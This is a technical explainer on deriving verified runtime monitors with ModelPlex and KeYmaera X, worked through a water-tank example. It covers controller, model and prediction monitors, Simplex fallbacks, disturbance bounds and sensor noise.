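The plant resets the stopwatch and then follows the differential equation. For the equation x′ = f the prover needs a solution, and x + fT is one: it equals x when T = 0, and it grows at the rate f. KeYmaera X proves this on the side. A run of the differential equation is then a choice of duration T, with two requirements. The conditions after the & sign must hold at every moment s between 0 and T, and the state at T must match the later reading:

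∃f ( −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ ∃T ≥ 0 ( ∀s from 0 to T (x + fs ≥ 0 ∧ s ≤ ε) ∧ x + fT = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ T = t⁺ ) )

No program is left, but the formula still contains quantifiers, the phrases "there is a flow", "there is a duration" and "for every moment". The equations at the end settle two of them. The flow can only be f⁺ and the duration can only be t⁺, so the prover substitutes those values:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ t⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ ∧ ∀s from 0 to t⁺ (x + f⁺s ≥ 0 ∧ s ≤ ε)

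By design, the prover waits for these equations to appear before choosing a value for the flow. If it had to choose as soon as it reached f := ∗, it would have to guess, because nothing at that point determines the value.

Quantifier elimination removes the last quantifier. It is an algorithm that converts any formula about real numbers, built from addition, multiplication and comparisons, into an equivalent one without quantifiers. In this case the answer is easy to see. The level changes along a straight line, so it stays non-negative throughout if it is non-negative at both ends. Every moment s is at most ε if the last one is. The finished monitor is

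−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

If a tank has m = 1 litre, ε = 2 seconds and an earlier level of 0.5 litres, the monitor allows a flow of at most (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 litres per second.

| Flow f⁺ | Time t⁺ | Later level x⁺ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.9 | passes |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.0 | alarm: the level should be 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | alarm: the flow is above 0.25 |
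| 0.2 | 3 | 1.1 | alarm: the cycle lasted too long |

The reading of 1.0 fails the check although the tank has not overflowed, and the third row fails although the water responded exactly as the controller commanded.

### Why the unproved parts become the checks

A theorem prover normally works backwards from the statement to be proved. It repeatedly reduces the statement to simpler goals and succeeds when every remaining goal is true for all values of the variables. The formula ⟨α∗⟩Υ⁺ can't be proved, because x⁺ could be any number and most numbers don't fit the model.

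ModelPlex builds the monitor from the goals left unproved when the proof of ⟨α∗⟩Υ⁺ fails. It applies the proof rules until only arithmetic is left. Some of the resulting goals are true whatever the readings are, such as the claim that x + fT solves x′ = f, or the equation f⁺ = f⁺ that the substitution leaves behind, and the prover proves these in advance. The truth of the others depends on the readings, and ModelPlex joins them with "and" to form the monitor. Because the rules are sound, ⟨α∗⟩Υ⁺ is true whenever the monitor is true.

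At runtime, the machine substitutes its actual readings into the remaining proof goals. If the goals are then true, the readings provide the premises that the proof lacked, and the proof is complete for that step of that machine. In his 2019 overview, Platzer therefore describes ModelPlex as conducting a proof about the real system by combining the model's safety proof with proofs that the monitors obtain at runtime.

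Doing the proof offline also moves the slow computation out of runtime. Deciding whether an arithmetic formula holds for all real numbers can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the formula's size, while evaluating it for given numbers takes time proportional to its length. *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover*, an overview of the tool, presents this shift as a major insight of the method, since the alternative is to run the model itself alongside the machine.

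Rounding can make a monitor give the wrong result. Suppose the level starts at 0.1 and the flow is 0.1 for 2 seconds. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a reading of 0.3 would fail the equation. Rounding can also hide a violation. Mitsch and Platzer therefore use interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper bound for each number and accepts x ≤ m only if the upper bound of x is no greater than the lower bound of m. Rounding can then cause a false alarm but cannot hide a violation. But intervals wider than a single point cannot establish that two numbers are exactly equal, so a usable model monitor needs some slack in its equation, and that slack has to come from the model.

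### What a passed check guarantees

Mitsch and Platzer state the correctness of the model monitor as a theorem. Suppose that:

- the safety claim A → [α∗]S has a proof;
- ν₀, ν₁, ν₂ and so on are the sensed states, and the variables that the model doesn't change stay constant throughout;
- the starting condition A holds in ν₀;
- each pair of successive states up to νₙ satisfies ⟨α∗⟩Υ⁺, or any formula that implies it.

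Then S holds in νₙ.

The proof uses induction to formalize the earlier argument that steps which fit the model together form a run of it. For n = 0, the run is empty, which the loop allows. If a run leads from ν₀ to νₙ and the pair (νₙ, νₙ₊₁) passes the check, then a run also leads from νₙ to νₙ₊₁. Joining the two gives a run of α∗ from ν₀ to νₙ₊₁.

Someone has to check the starting condition A separately before monitoring begins, because the tank's monitor does not require the level to be below m and will accept a tank that is too full. With m = 1, ε = 2 and an earlier level of 1.2, the flow limit is −0.1. If the controller drains at that rate for one second and the level falls to 1.1, the step satisfies every part of the monitor. The monitor checks only that each step fits the model, which keeps a safe tank safe but does not guarantee the safety of a tank that was overfull at the start.

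Mitsch and Platzer show that variables may change freely if they do not appear in the model, the safety condition or the monitor. Taken literally, the requirement that all other variables stay constant would rule out most real surroundings, where the water temperature, for example, varies. An engineer who wants to be sure that a constant such as ε stays the same can add that condition to the monitor. By a further corollary, passed checks preserve the invariant J as well as S, so the safety proof still applies to the next cycle.

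The theorem covers only the moments when the sensors take a reading. A surge could raise the tank's level from 0.5 to 1.1, and if the level fell to 0.9 by the next reading, the monitor would accept that reading.

### The controller monitor

The model monitor checks a cycle after it is complete. ModelPlex uses the same formula, with one extra step, to derive the controller monitor, which checks a decision before it reaches the valves.

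The step uses the fact that a differential equation in a hybrid program may run for any length of time, including none. With H for the condition after the & sign, this gives the rule

H ∧ P → ⟨x′ = θ & H⟩P

where θ stands for the right-hand side of the equation. If P and H hold now, a run of zero seconds reaches P. Applied to one cycle, the rule shows that ⟨ctrl⟩(Υ⁺ ∧ H) implies ⟨ctrl ; plant⟩Υ⁺, and this shorter formula has no differential equation in it. Skipping the motion is reasonable because the later state now means something different: the state just after the controller has decided and before anything has moved.

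For the tank, with the stopwatch freshly reset, what remains is

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x ≥ 0

The theorem for controller monitors assumes that the invariant J holds in the current state, which the model monitor ensures. If the controller's decision then passes the check, the model's controller could have made that decision, J still holds immediately after it, and the model of the plant has at least one run from the resulting state. J still holds because a decision followed by zero seconds of motion counts as a complete cycle, and complete cycles preserve J. The same safety proof shows that J will also hold at the next reading, as long as the water behaves as modeled until then.

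Without the model monitor, that first assumption has no support. The two monitors also catch different faults, as Mitsch and Platzer show in a simulation of the tank with a 2-second cycle. The model monitor runs at the start of each cycle, before the controller, and the controller monitor runs between the decision and the valves. At 4 seconds the controller chooses a flow that is too high. The controller monitor rejects it, and the fallback drains the tank instead. With the model monitor alone, the bad decision would have gone unnoticed for another cycle. From 12 to 14 seconds a disturbance adds 0.05 litres per second. The controller's orders are still fine, so the controller monitor rejects nothing, but the model monitor detects the discrepancy at 14 seconds.

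In the tank example, the model monitor can also raise a false alarm after the controller monitor has accepted the controller's choice. Suppose the level is 0.4 and the controller orders an outflow of 0.3 for 2 seconds. The controller monitor accepts this because the flow is above −1. A real tank would run dry after about 1.3 seconds and read 0 at the end. The model monitor compares that reading with 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, an impossible level, and raises an alarm, although the tank is just empty with its outlet open. The mismatch arises because the model's differential equation has to stop when the level reaches 0, and the controller runs again at that moment, while a real controller on a fixed timer waits for its next scheduled run. Limiting the outflow to x/ε would remove the alarm, and so would a model in which an empty tank stays empty.

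ModelPlex has a third kind of check, the prediction monitor, which also checks that J will stay true through the coming cycle even if the plant deviates from the model by a stated amount.

### When the derivation is sure to succeed

Proofs about hybrid systems often need human ingenuity, mainly in two places: finding an invariant for a loop and finding one for a differential equation. For a large class of models, monitor synthesis needs neither. Mitsch and Platzer prove that an algorithm can always produce the monitors if the model meets these conditions:

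- It has the form ctrl ; plant, repeated, with no further loops inside a cycle.
- Its differential equations are solvable.
- For a prediction monitor, the disturbance is constant and additive, which means that it shifts each rate of change by at most a fixed amount δ in either direction.

The first condition matters because the rule that removed the outer loop relies on the monitor running once per cycle. A controller that loops through a list of obstacles before deciding has an inner loop, and no sensor reading marks the end of each pass. The second condition lets the prover replace an equation with its solution, as it did with x + fT. For quantifier elimination to work, the solution must also stay within ordinary arithmetic. This is true for a car with constant braking, whose position is a quadratic function of time, but not for a robot driving along a circular arc, whose position involves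 sines and cosines. With a disturbance of the third kind, the level after T seconds lies within δT of the undisturbed solution, so the prover can use a formula in that case too.

Under these conditions it is also decidable whether a given formula is a correct monitor. Synthesis is therefore computable, because one can list all formulas and test each until one is correct. This is a poor way to build a monitor, since the first correct formula on the list might be "false". Mitsch and Platzer's second proof is more useful. It shows that whenever a program or a quantifier is left in the formula during a derivation, some rule applies and removes it.

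A controller monitor does not need the solvability condition, because its derivation skips the differential equation. The 2016 evaluation could therefore include a robot whose equations do not meet that condition.

### The 2016 evaluation

Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for the tank and for models from four earlier studies: adaptive cruise control, a car that obeys changing speed limits, the European Train Control System, and a ground robot that avoids obstacles. They compared KeYmaera X, which was new at the time, with its predecessor KeYmaera 3. For size they counted the arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in each formula. The results for controller monitors were as follows, with times in seconds on a 2.4 GHz computer:

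| Model | Operators, KeYmaera X | Operators, KeYmaera 3 | Time, KeYmaera X | Time, KeYmaera 3 (synthesis + recheck) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 12 | 20 | 0.3 | 1.3 + 4.9 |
| Cruise control | 78 | 84 | 3.3 | 12.7 + over 1,000 |
| Speed limits | 163 | 2,452 | 2.1 | 0.7 + 205 |
| Ground robot | 108 | 121 | 23.4 | 23.5 + over 1,000 |
| Train control | not reported | 153 | not reported | not reported |

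Any processor can easily evaluate a formula with 163 operators within a control cycle. The safety proofs behind the models were much larger, and the robot's proof took 3,350 steps and split into 225 branches.

The recheck in the last column was necessary because the older prover splits a proof into separate branches. This is convenient when every branch will eventually close, but in monitor synthesis some branches stay open by design, and each repeats nearly the same conditions. For cruise control, the raw formula was about ten times as long as the final one. Mathematica, a commercial algebra program, shortened the formulas without a proof, so KeYmaera 3 had to verify the shortened versions. Verification took 226,543 proof steps for the speed-limit controller.

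KeYmaera X rewrites parts of a formula in place and keeps a single open branch. What remains on that branch at the end is the monitor. The method needs no outside simplification and produces a proof of correctness as it goes. All its derivations ran automatically. The times in the table are for the faster of two strategies, which keeps track of where to apply the next step. The slower one searches the whole formula for that place and took 72 seconds for the robot.

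Model monitors were harder to derive because they must also cover the motion. KeYmaera X produced one for the tank, with 58 operators. The older prover's version had 32 after simplification, and the formula derived above has fewer than 20, so the automatic result presumably still contained much repetition. For the two car models, only KeYmaera 3 could produce model monitors, with 1,111 operators for cruise control and 19,850 for speed limits. Both were too large for Mathematica to simplify. They also took a lot of manual work. In the shorter of two derivations for speed limits, a person carried out 335 of the 487 steps.

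At that stage KeYmaera X couldn't handle differential inequalities, or arbitrary differential equations under a diamond modality. It therefore generated no prediction monitors and only one model monitor, for the tank. The evaluation's only prediction monitor, also for the tank, came from KeYmaera 3 and had 43 operators. The safety proofs also came from KeYmaera 3, and Mitsch and Platzer did not repeat them in KeYmaera X, so the monitors it generated relied on proofs from a different program.

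### What KeYmaera X can generate now

The gap in model monitors closed first. Version 4.3 of KeYmaera X, from November 2016, offered both controller and model monitors in the web interface, according to the developers' release notes, *Older News*. A release in May 2017 extended the equation solver for diamond formulas. By 2018 Mitsch and Platzer could derive model monitors with KeYmaera X for the tank, train control, road traffic, the ground robot and a pair of aircraft, one of which turns in a circle to avoid the other.

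By then, quantifier elimination had become the most computationally demanding step. It is hardest when the sensors are imprecise, because the monitor must then check whether some true state could explain the readings, and each unknown true value adds a quantifier. The prover can simplify the task by treating alternatives in a formula separately and by moving any part that doesn't mention the unknown value outside the quantifier. Even so, elimination took about 19 minutes for the robot with an imprecise sensor, and the formula grew from 513 operators to 10,980. Elimination is done only once, during design, and a processor can still evaluate ten thousand operations in a fraction of a millisecond.

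Later releases of KeYmaera X mostly made the monitors easier to use. According to the current release notes, a January 2021 version added a new interface for the whole ModelPlex process, including the proofs and the exported code, and an October 2021 version could export monitors to Python. Version 5, released in August 2022, introduced functions defined through differential equations, such as sine, cosine and the exponential, and monitors have supported such functions since June 2023. The July 2025 release from the developers' group, LS-Lab (2025), fixes two faults and adds nothing to monitoring.

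A monitor can still be built when a model's differential equation has no convenient solution. KeYmaera X's programmer reference, *object ModelPlex extends ModelPlexTrait with Logging*, describes a function that replaces a differential equation with the invariants used in its safety proof. The function returns the changed model and a way to prove it safe from the original proof. For the bouncing ball, the changed model would replace the equations of motion with just the energy equation and the condition x ≥ 0. A monitor based on it would accept a ball that fell in half the proper time, provided its speed matched its height. The safety guarantee still holds because the proof used only those two facts, but the monitor detects fewer departures from the model than one built on the full solution.

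The same documentation includes a function that builds a sandbox around an unverified controller. The sandbox models the controller as a source of arbitrary values, passes them through the monitor, and runs a fallback whenever the check fails. The function outputs a safety claim for the whole system, with a proof. This is the Simplex design with an automatically derived switching condition.

Some of the tool's other shortcuts come with no guarantee. One set of functions approximates differential equations with Euler's method, which takes small straight steps, and the documentation labels it "not a proof". A monitor derived this way may be useful for testing, but the correctness theorem doesn't apply to it.

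KeYmaera X still does not appear to generate prediction monitors automatically. Its main synthesis function accepts two kinds of monitor, controller and model, and a helper written for prediction monitors is marked "Unused so far". An engineer who wants a prediction monitor would have to guide the proof by hand, as Mitsch and Platzer did for the tank, where 31 of the 135 steps were manual.

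## What can still be guaranteed once a departure is detected?

The guarantee that remains depends on whether the fault has already had a physical effect. If the controller monitor rejects an order before it reaches the tank's valves, the fallback controller can issue a different order, and the rejected one has no effect on the water. If the water's behavior departs from the model, the model monitor detects this at the next reading, and by then the tank may have overflowed.

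Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove a recoverability theorem for each case. They count any program as a fallback if all its decisions pass the controller monitor. For a tank that holds m = 1 litre, with a cycle of ε = 2 seconds and a current level of 0.5 litres, a fallback could drain the tank at full speed, shut both valves, or even keep filling at 0.25 litres per second.

### Replacing a bad decision

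Suppose the advanced controller orders a flow of 0.4 at that level, where the limit is 0.25. The controller monitor rejects the order, and the fallback picks a permitted flow. The theorem for control decisions guarantees that if the invariant J held before the rejected order, it also holds after the coming cycle, because the fallback's decision passes the monitor and any decision that passes begins a cycle that preserves J.

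This argument doesn't depend on the rejected order, so it holds however bad that order was. It requires that the system can discard the order before it has any lasting physical effect, and that the plant follows its model during the next cycle.

### Recovering from a plant departure

Suppose J holds at time 0, the readings at 0 and 2 seconds fit the model, and the change between 2 and 4 seconds does not. The theorem for plant departures shows that if the fallback takes over at 2 seconds, J holds in every state the model's plant can reach from there.

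But the alarm sounds at 4 seconds. At 2 seconds every check had passed, so nothing triggered the fallback. Mitsch and Platzer state that the model permits recovery from a departure provided the fallback takes over as the departure begins. The theorem also assumes that the plant follows the model once the fallback has control, but the real plant has just failed to follow it. The theorem therefore establishes that the state at the last accepted reading was recoverable, but not whether the state at the alarm is.

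In the tank, the model monitor may raise the alarm only after an overflow has begun. Suppose the level is 0.5 litres at 2 seconds. The controller sets a flow of 0.25 litres per second, which the model allows, and an unmodelled inflow adds 0.05. The level therefore rises by 0.3 litres per second, passes the maximum at about 3.7 seconds and is 1.1 litres at the next sensor reading, at 4 seconds. The model predicted 1.0, so the monitor raises the alarm a third of a second after the overflow began.

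The same disturbance did no harm in the simulation that Mitsch and Platzer ran for their 2016 paper. The controller had reduced its flow when the disturbance began, and the extra inflow added only 0.1 litres in the 2 seconds before the alarm, which they note was small enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe. But only the model and controller monitors were running, and neither had made the controller leave that much room. If the controller had been using its full allowance, the same 0.1 litres would have overflowed.

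When the alarm comes in time, the original proof can still guarantee safety from the reading that raised it. J is an arithmetic formula, so the computer can check whether it is true at that reading. If it is, and the plant has returned to its modelled behaviour, the fallback's next decision starts an ordinary cycle, which preserves J.

If the departure continues, the choice of fallback matters. In the example where the inlet sticks open, the level rises from 0.3 to 0.7 while the controller orders no flow. At 0.7 the controller monitor allows any flow from −1 to 0.15, so shutting the valves and draining at full speed both count as fallbacks. If the controller orders the valves shut, the stuck inlet raises the level to 1.1 two seconds later. Draining at full speed lowers the level by 0.8 litres per second. Either fallback satisfies the theorem, because both are safe in a model where valves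 don't stick.

### Leaving room in advance

To be sure that the tank is still safe when the alarm sounds, the controller has to leave room for the departure before it happens. This is the job of the prediction monitor, which Mitsch and Platzer define as

⟨ctrl⟩(Υ⁺ ∧ H ∧ [δplant]J)

Without its last part, this is the controller monitor. The addition, [δplant]J, requires J to hold after every run of a plant that may deviate from the model. For the tank, the equation x′ = f becomes a range:

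f − δ ≤ x′ ≤ f + δ, for at most ε seconds

Here δ is the disturbance bound, the largest deviation that the monitor allows for. The formula needs both of dL's operators. The diamond expresses that the model's controller could have made this decision, and the box expresses that every disturbed motion that might follow it is safe.

The disturbance may vary during the cycle, so the prover has no single solution to substitute for the level. It can use a ceiling instead. After t seconds the level is at most x + (f + δ)t, because the level starts at that ceiling and never rises faster than it does. The ceiling must stay at or below m for the whole cycle. If f + δ is positive, the ceiling is highest at the end, which gives

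x + (f + δ)ε ≤ m, or equivalently f ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ

If f + δ is zero or negative, the level can't rise, and the inequality holds anyway because J already ensures x ≤ m. The finished monitor is therefore

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ ∧ x ≥ 0

With δ = 0.05 and a level of 0.5, the largest permitted flow falls from 0.25 to 0.20. If the extra inflow of 0.05 then occurs, the level reaches exactly 1.0. The model monitor still raises an alarm because the predicted level was 0.9, but the tank does not overflow.

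The correctness theorem for prediction monitors assumes that the model has a safety proof with invariant J, that J holds now, and that the controller's decision passes the check. J then holds in every state the plant can reach in the next ε seconds, as long as the plant's rate of change stays within δ of the modelled rate. This includes the moments between readings, which the theorem for model monitors does not cover. If the model monitor raises an alarm about a deviation within the bound, the fallback therefore starts from a state where J holds.

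The fallback's decision must also pass the prediction monitor. In a full tank the limit is −0.05, so shutting the valves is not enough and the fallback must drain at least 0.05 litres per second. It can drain fast enough as long as δ is at most 1, the capacity of the outlet. If δ is larger, no decision passes when the tank is full. The 2018 definition of a fallback requires only that its decision pass the controller monitor, so the designer has to show separately that it passes the prediction monitor.

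Allowing for a disturbance also costs capacity. The controller can hold the level steady only up to m − δε, and above that it must drain, whether or not a disturbance occurs:

| Disturbance bound δ (litres per second) | Largest flow allowed at level 0.5 | Highest level the controller can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |

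A bound of 0.5 keeps the tank safe but makes it useless. Checking more often is a better remedy than reducing the bound, because the lost capacity is δ multiplied by ε. If the controller ran every 0.1 seconds, giving up 0.1 litres of capacity would cover a deviation of 1 litre per second, as much as the inlet pipe can deliver when its valve sticks fully open.

Mitsch and Platzer include the controller's actual decision in the formula because a monitor that ignored it would be more restrictive. In the tank, such a monitor would have to assume the largest flow the model allows. That flow fills the tank exactly by the end of a full cycle, so any disturbance would overfill it, and the check would never pass.

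### Why there has to be a bound

No monitor can keep the tank safe under every possible disturbance, because a reading gives no information about the level between that reading and the next unless something limits how fast the level can change.

If two readings taken 2 seconds apart are both 0.5 litres, the water may have stood still in between, or it may have surged to 1.2 litres and fallen back. More accurate readings wouldn't rule out the surge, but a limit on the rate of change could. If the level can't change by more than 0.5 litres per second, it can't have exceeded 1.0 litres, which it would reach by rising at the full rate for one second and then falling at the full rate for the next. In general, if the readings are a and b, the time between them is T and the fastest possible rate is r, the level in between was at most (a + b + rT)/2.

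In 2007, Platzer and Clarke proved in *The Image Computation Problem in Hybrid Systems Model Checking* that simulation can't determine in general whether a continuous motion ever enters a forbidden region, even for a single stretch of continuous motion. A program can calculate the motion's value as precisely as it likes at any points it chooses, but only at finitely many. Calculating the rate of change at those points doesn't solve the problem either, because the motion can still enter the region between them.

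A known bound b on the rate of change over the whole region removes the difficulty. By the mean value theorem, the motion can differ from its value at the nearest calculated point by at most b times the distance to that point, so a fine enough grid gives any desired accuracy. Platzer and Clarke also showed that, under fairly mild assumptions, numerical methods can make the probability of a wrong verdict as small as desired, though they cannot give certainty.

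A runtime monitor has a harder task than the simulation program. It gets only one reading per cycle, can't go back for more, and must also cover future behavior, for which it has no readings. Mitsch and Platzer conclude that unlimited deviation between readings is unsafe whatever the controller does. If the designer has no bound on that deviation, the model monitor still correctly detects departures at the readings. The fallback then acts as early as it can, but this does not guarantee safety.

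The disturbance bound has to come from knowledge of the machine, such as the width of a pipe or the power of an engine, because readings can refute a bound but can't prove it. With a bound of δ = 0.05, a flow of 0.2 for 2 seconds should bring the level from 0.5 to somewhere between 0.8 and 1.0. A reading of 1.05 would show that the bound was too small, but only after the overflow. Even a bound that has held for a thousand cycles may be too small for a fault that hasn't occurred yet. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent alarms from the model monitor as a sign that engineers should revise the model.

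### When the fallback relies on the failed model

An alarm from the model monitor is evidence against the same model that the fallback's proof relies on. Mitsch and Platzer take their fail-safe action from the verified model's own controller. How much this matters depends on which part of the model is wrong. For example, an extra inflow leaves the outlet working, so draining still helps.

A blocked outlet is worse because it can go unnoticed. While the controller is filling the tank or holding its level, the outlet is shut anyway, so every reading fits the model. Suppose the controller is holding the level at 0.9 when an extra inflow of 0.05 begins. After 2 seconds the level is 1.0, the model monitor raises an alarm and the fallback commands the tank to drain at 1 litre per second. Because the outlet is blocked, the tank overflows at once. The prediction monitor had worked as designed, since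 the plant stayed within a disturbance bound of 0.05 until the drain command raised the deviation to 1.05. Weak brakes on a car can also stay hidden until the fallback brakes hard.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes Simplex as a way to let the advanced controller act only while the assumptions behind its behaviour hold. The basic design lets the fallback controller act whether or not its own assumptions hold, because there is no other controller to take over from it.

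Designers may not have verified the fallback even within the model. *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture* notes that verifying a realistic fallback is typically the bottleneck, and that it is common to assume both that the fallback is correct and that its recoverable region is known. The runtime checks of Black-Box Simplex, also described in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021), make the first assumption unnecessary, but they also depend on the model.

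Shared hardware creates a further dependence. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that separating the two controllers in a diagram doesn't make them independent. A safety case has to cover the sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory they share, and how they could fail together. It also has to show that the decision module detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the system in its safe set. If both of the tank's controllers use the same level sensor and it reads 0.1 too low, the fallback receives the same wrong reading.

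*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicated learned components remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults. Using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor reduces the number of failures they share. For example, a float sensor would be better paired with a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank than with another float.

### Margins, spare fallbacks and shutdown

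Designers have three main ways to make the fallback less dependent on an exact model. The most common is to add a safety margin, as the prediction monitor does. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* applies this idea to systems too complicated to model accurately. It bounds the error of an approximate model, builds that bound into the barrier certificate and proves the resulting switching condition correct. The guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the error bound holds for it.

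In RSimplex, the design that measures the model's error, Wang and colleagues shrink the safe region by the greatest distance that the real state can deviate from the ideal one. If the possible error is too large, no region is left. A faster filter in the fallback reduces this distance but can make the system less stable. Stronger feedback also reduces it, but can stretch the region into an ellipsoid so thin that little or nothing remains once it is shrunk.

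The error monitor can also miss disturbances that oscillate quickly. In one simulation, Wang and colleagues introduced a fault that tripled the size of a disturbance and made it oscillate 150 times a second. The monitor's filter smoothed most of it away, so the estimate never crossed the alarm threshold. In such cases the system switches to the fallback only at the edge of the safe region, so it takes longer to settle.

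Another approach is to keep several fallbacks. Each has its own safe region, and the system may operate anywhere in the union of these regions. When it has to switch, it picks a fallback whose region contains the current state. Wang and colleagues tested three fallbacks on a simulated aircraft. A software failure drove the aircraft to the edge of the combined region, where one of the three took over and brought it back despite two later physical faults. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* also lets the system switch from one fallback to another after the first handover.

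The larger region gives the advanced controller more freedom, but it helps when the model is wrong only if the fallbacks fail for different reasons. The three aircraft fallbacks differ in feedback strength, but all move the same elevator, the control surface that pitches the nose up or down. If the elevator jams, all three fail, and the RSimplex proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that actuators don't fail. A car that can brake or swerve has two fallbacks, but both need the tires to grip the road. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* leaves wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits to future work, although these are among the departures most likely to defeat a car's fallback.

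Having several fallbacks is also of little use unless the system can identify what has broken. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a presentation on a programme funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, combines several recovery actions with a separate component that detects and isolates hardware faults. RSimplex can partly distinguish physical faults from software faults without such a component. Its error estimate responds to physical faults but not to bad commands from the advanced controller, so if the state drifts towards the edge of the region while the estimate stays low, that suggests a software fault.

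*Certifiable State Integrity* describes a system that keeps several models. When a car's wheels stop behaving as the dry-road model predicts, the system gives more weight to a model for slippery roads. While neither model clearly fits, the monitor can request the fallback. The paper offers this as an illustration, not a result, and lists what a real test would have to include, such as tyres the system has never seen, roads with different grip under different wheels, grip that changes gradually, and faults that look like a change of road. The approach also works only if the difference shows in the wheels' behaviour before the car has to stop.

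The remaining option is to shut down into a state that stays safe without further control. This option relies least on the model, because the fallback has to be right only until the system reaches that state. A slow ground robot can stop, and a tank can sit empty with its supply closed. An aircraft in flight has no such state, and neither does the inverted pendulum from the early Simplex demonstration. Even where a safe state exists, the system takes time to reach it. Switching off an insulin pump leaves the insulin already delivered in the body, and a car without power keeps rolling.

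Shutdown can also fail because of a hidden fault, so it makes sense to test the equipment it relies on regularly. If the tank's controller opened the outlet for one cycle every hour while the level was low, the model monitor would detect a blockage when the level did not fall, and there would still be time to close the supply by hand.

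## How can a monitor allow for noise, and what does it then miss?

The tank's model monitor requires x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ to hold exactly, and a real sensor's readings won't satisfy that for long. If the level is 0.5 litres and the controller lets in 0.2 litres per second for 2 seconds, the next reading should be 0.9 litres. A reading of 0.903 raises an alarm, and the fallback controller drains the tank although nothing is wrong. Mitsch and Platzer point out that a monitor built from an exact model is safe but likely to trigger the fallback rather often.

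To allow for noise without losing the guarantee, the model itself has to include the noise, and the safety proof has to hold for that model. Widening only the monitor's check, for example to accept any reading within 0.1 litres of the prediction, breaks the guarantee. Suppose the level is 0.5 litres, the controller uses its full allowance of 0.25 litres per second, and a disturbance adds another 0.04 litres per second. After 2 seconds the level is 1.08 litres. The prediction was 1.0, so the widened check accepts the reading, and the tank overflows without an alarm. The correctness theorem does not cover this step because the exact model does not allow it.

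### Putting the uncertainty into the model

Mitsch and Platzer's 2016 paper does this for the tank with three bounds. The controller no longer sees the true level x but a sensed level x_s, which is wrong by at most u. Its clock may run slow by a fraction c. The water may flow in up to d times as fast as the controller ordered. The limits on the flow become

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x_s − u)(1 − c)/(dε)

Each symbol in the upper limit stands for a worst case. The true level may be as high as x_s + u, which leaves room for m − x_s − u litres. A cycle of ε seconds on a slow clock can last ε/(1 − c) real seconds, during which the level can rise at the rate fd.

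With m = 1, x_s = 0.5 and ε = 2, the exact model allows a flow of up to 0.25 litres per second. Allowing for a sensor error of 0.05 lowers this limit to 0.225. Also allowing for a clock that runs 2% slow lowers it to about 0.22, and adding a valve that can deliver 10% too much lowers it to about 0.20. At that final limit, if every error is at its worst, the tank is exactly full when the controller next runs.

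The new plant equation is x′ ≤ fd, which sets only an upper limit on x′, the rate at which the level changes. A slow leak violates the exact model but fits this one. However, multiplying by d can cause false alarms when the tank drains. If the controller commands an outflow of 0.5 litres per second and d = 1.1, the inequality requires the level to fall by at least 0.55 litres per second, so the monitor would raise an alarm even if the tank drained at the commanded rate. Adding a fixed amount δ to the flow instead avoids this.

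The monitor for this model checks whether some average flow and some average clock rate, both within their bounds, can explain the new values. The disturbance may fluctuate during the cycle, but only its average affects the level at the end, so the prover can replace the disturbance with a constant and solve the equation as before.

### When nobody can measure the true level

That monitor still depends on the true level x, but the computer has only the reading x_s. In 2018, Mitsch and Platzer extended ModelPlex to systems with variables that no sensor reports. Their monitors check whether any values of the hidden variables would explain the readings.

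Take an imprecise valve first. They write the model so that the controller picks a flow f and the program then picks the actual flow f̃ from a range around it, a pattern they name disturbance normal form:

ctrl ; f̃ := ∗ ; ?(f − δ ≤ f̃ ≤ f + δ) ; plant

The water follows f̃, which the monitor cannot see. The monitor's formula is therefore ⟨α⟩∃f̃⁺ Υ⁺, where the quantifier removes the need to know the later value of f̃. If the level sensor is perfect, the equation in the tank's monitor becomes

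|x⁺ − (x + f⁺t⁺)| ≤ δt⁺

With δ = 0.05 and a 2-second cycle, this accepts readings up to 0.1 litres from the prediction, the same tolerance that let the tank overflow in the earlier example. The tolerance is safe here because the proof must now cover the imprecise valve. That requirement lowers the largest flow at level 0.5 to 0.20, as the prediction monitor did. Mitsch and Platzer prove that every accepted step preserves the invariant J, provided J does not contain the hidden flow.

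For an imprecise sensor, the model takes a new reading at the end of each cycle, within u of the true level. The monitor checks whether some true level near the old reading could have led to some true level near the new one. If the valve is exact, this comes to

|x_s⁺ − (x_s + f⁺t⁺)| ≤ 2u

The tolerance is 2u because the two readings can be wrong in opposite directions.

An explanation that fits the readings may not be the true one. The monitor might find that a level of 0.93 explains a reading of 0.95 when the actual level is 0.99. Mitsch and Platzer therefore require that every level within u of the current reading satisfy J, and that the controller choose a flow that keeps this true for the next reading. They call such a program contraction-safe.

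For the tank's upper limit, this requires a margin of three times the sensor error. The true level may be u above the current reading, the next reading may be u above the true level at that time, and the levels compatible with that reading extend another u higher. The limit on the flow is therefore (m − x_s − 3u)/ε. With u = 0.05 and a reading of 0.5, that is 0.175 litres per second, compared with 0.225 if the controller only has to keep the true level safe. In return, the theorem guarantees that J holds for the actual level after every accepted step, even though that level is unknown, provided the sensor's error never exceeds u.

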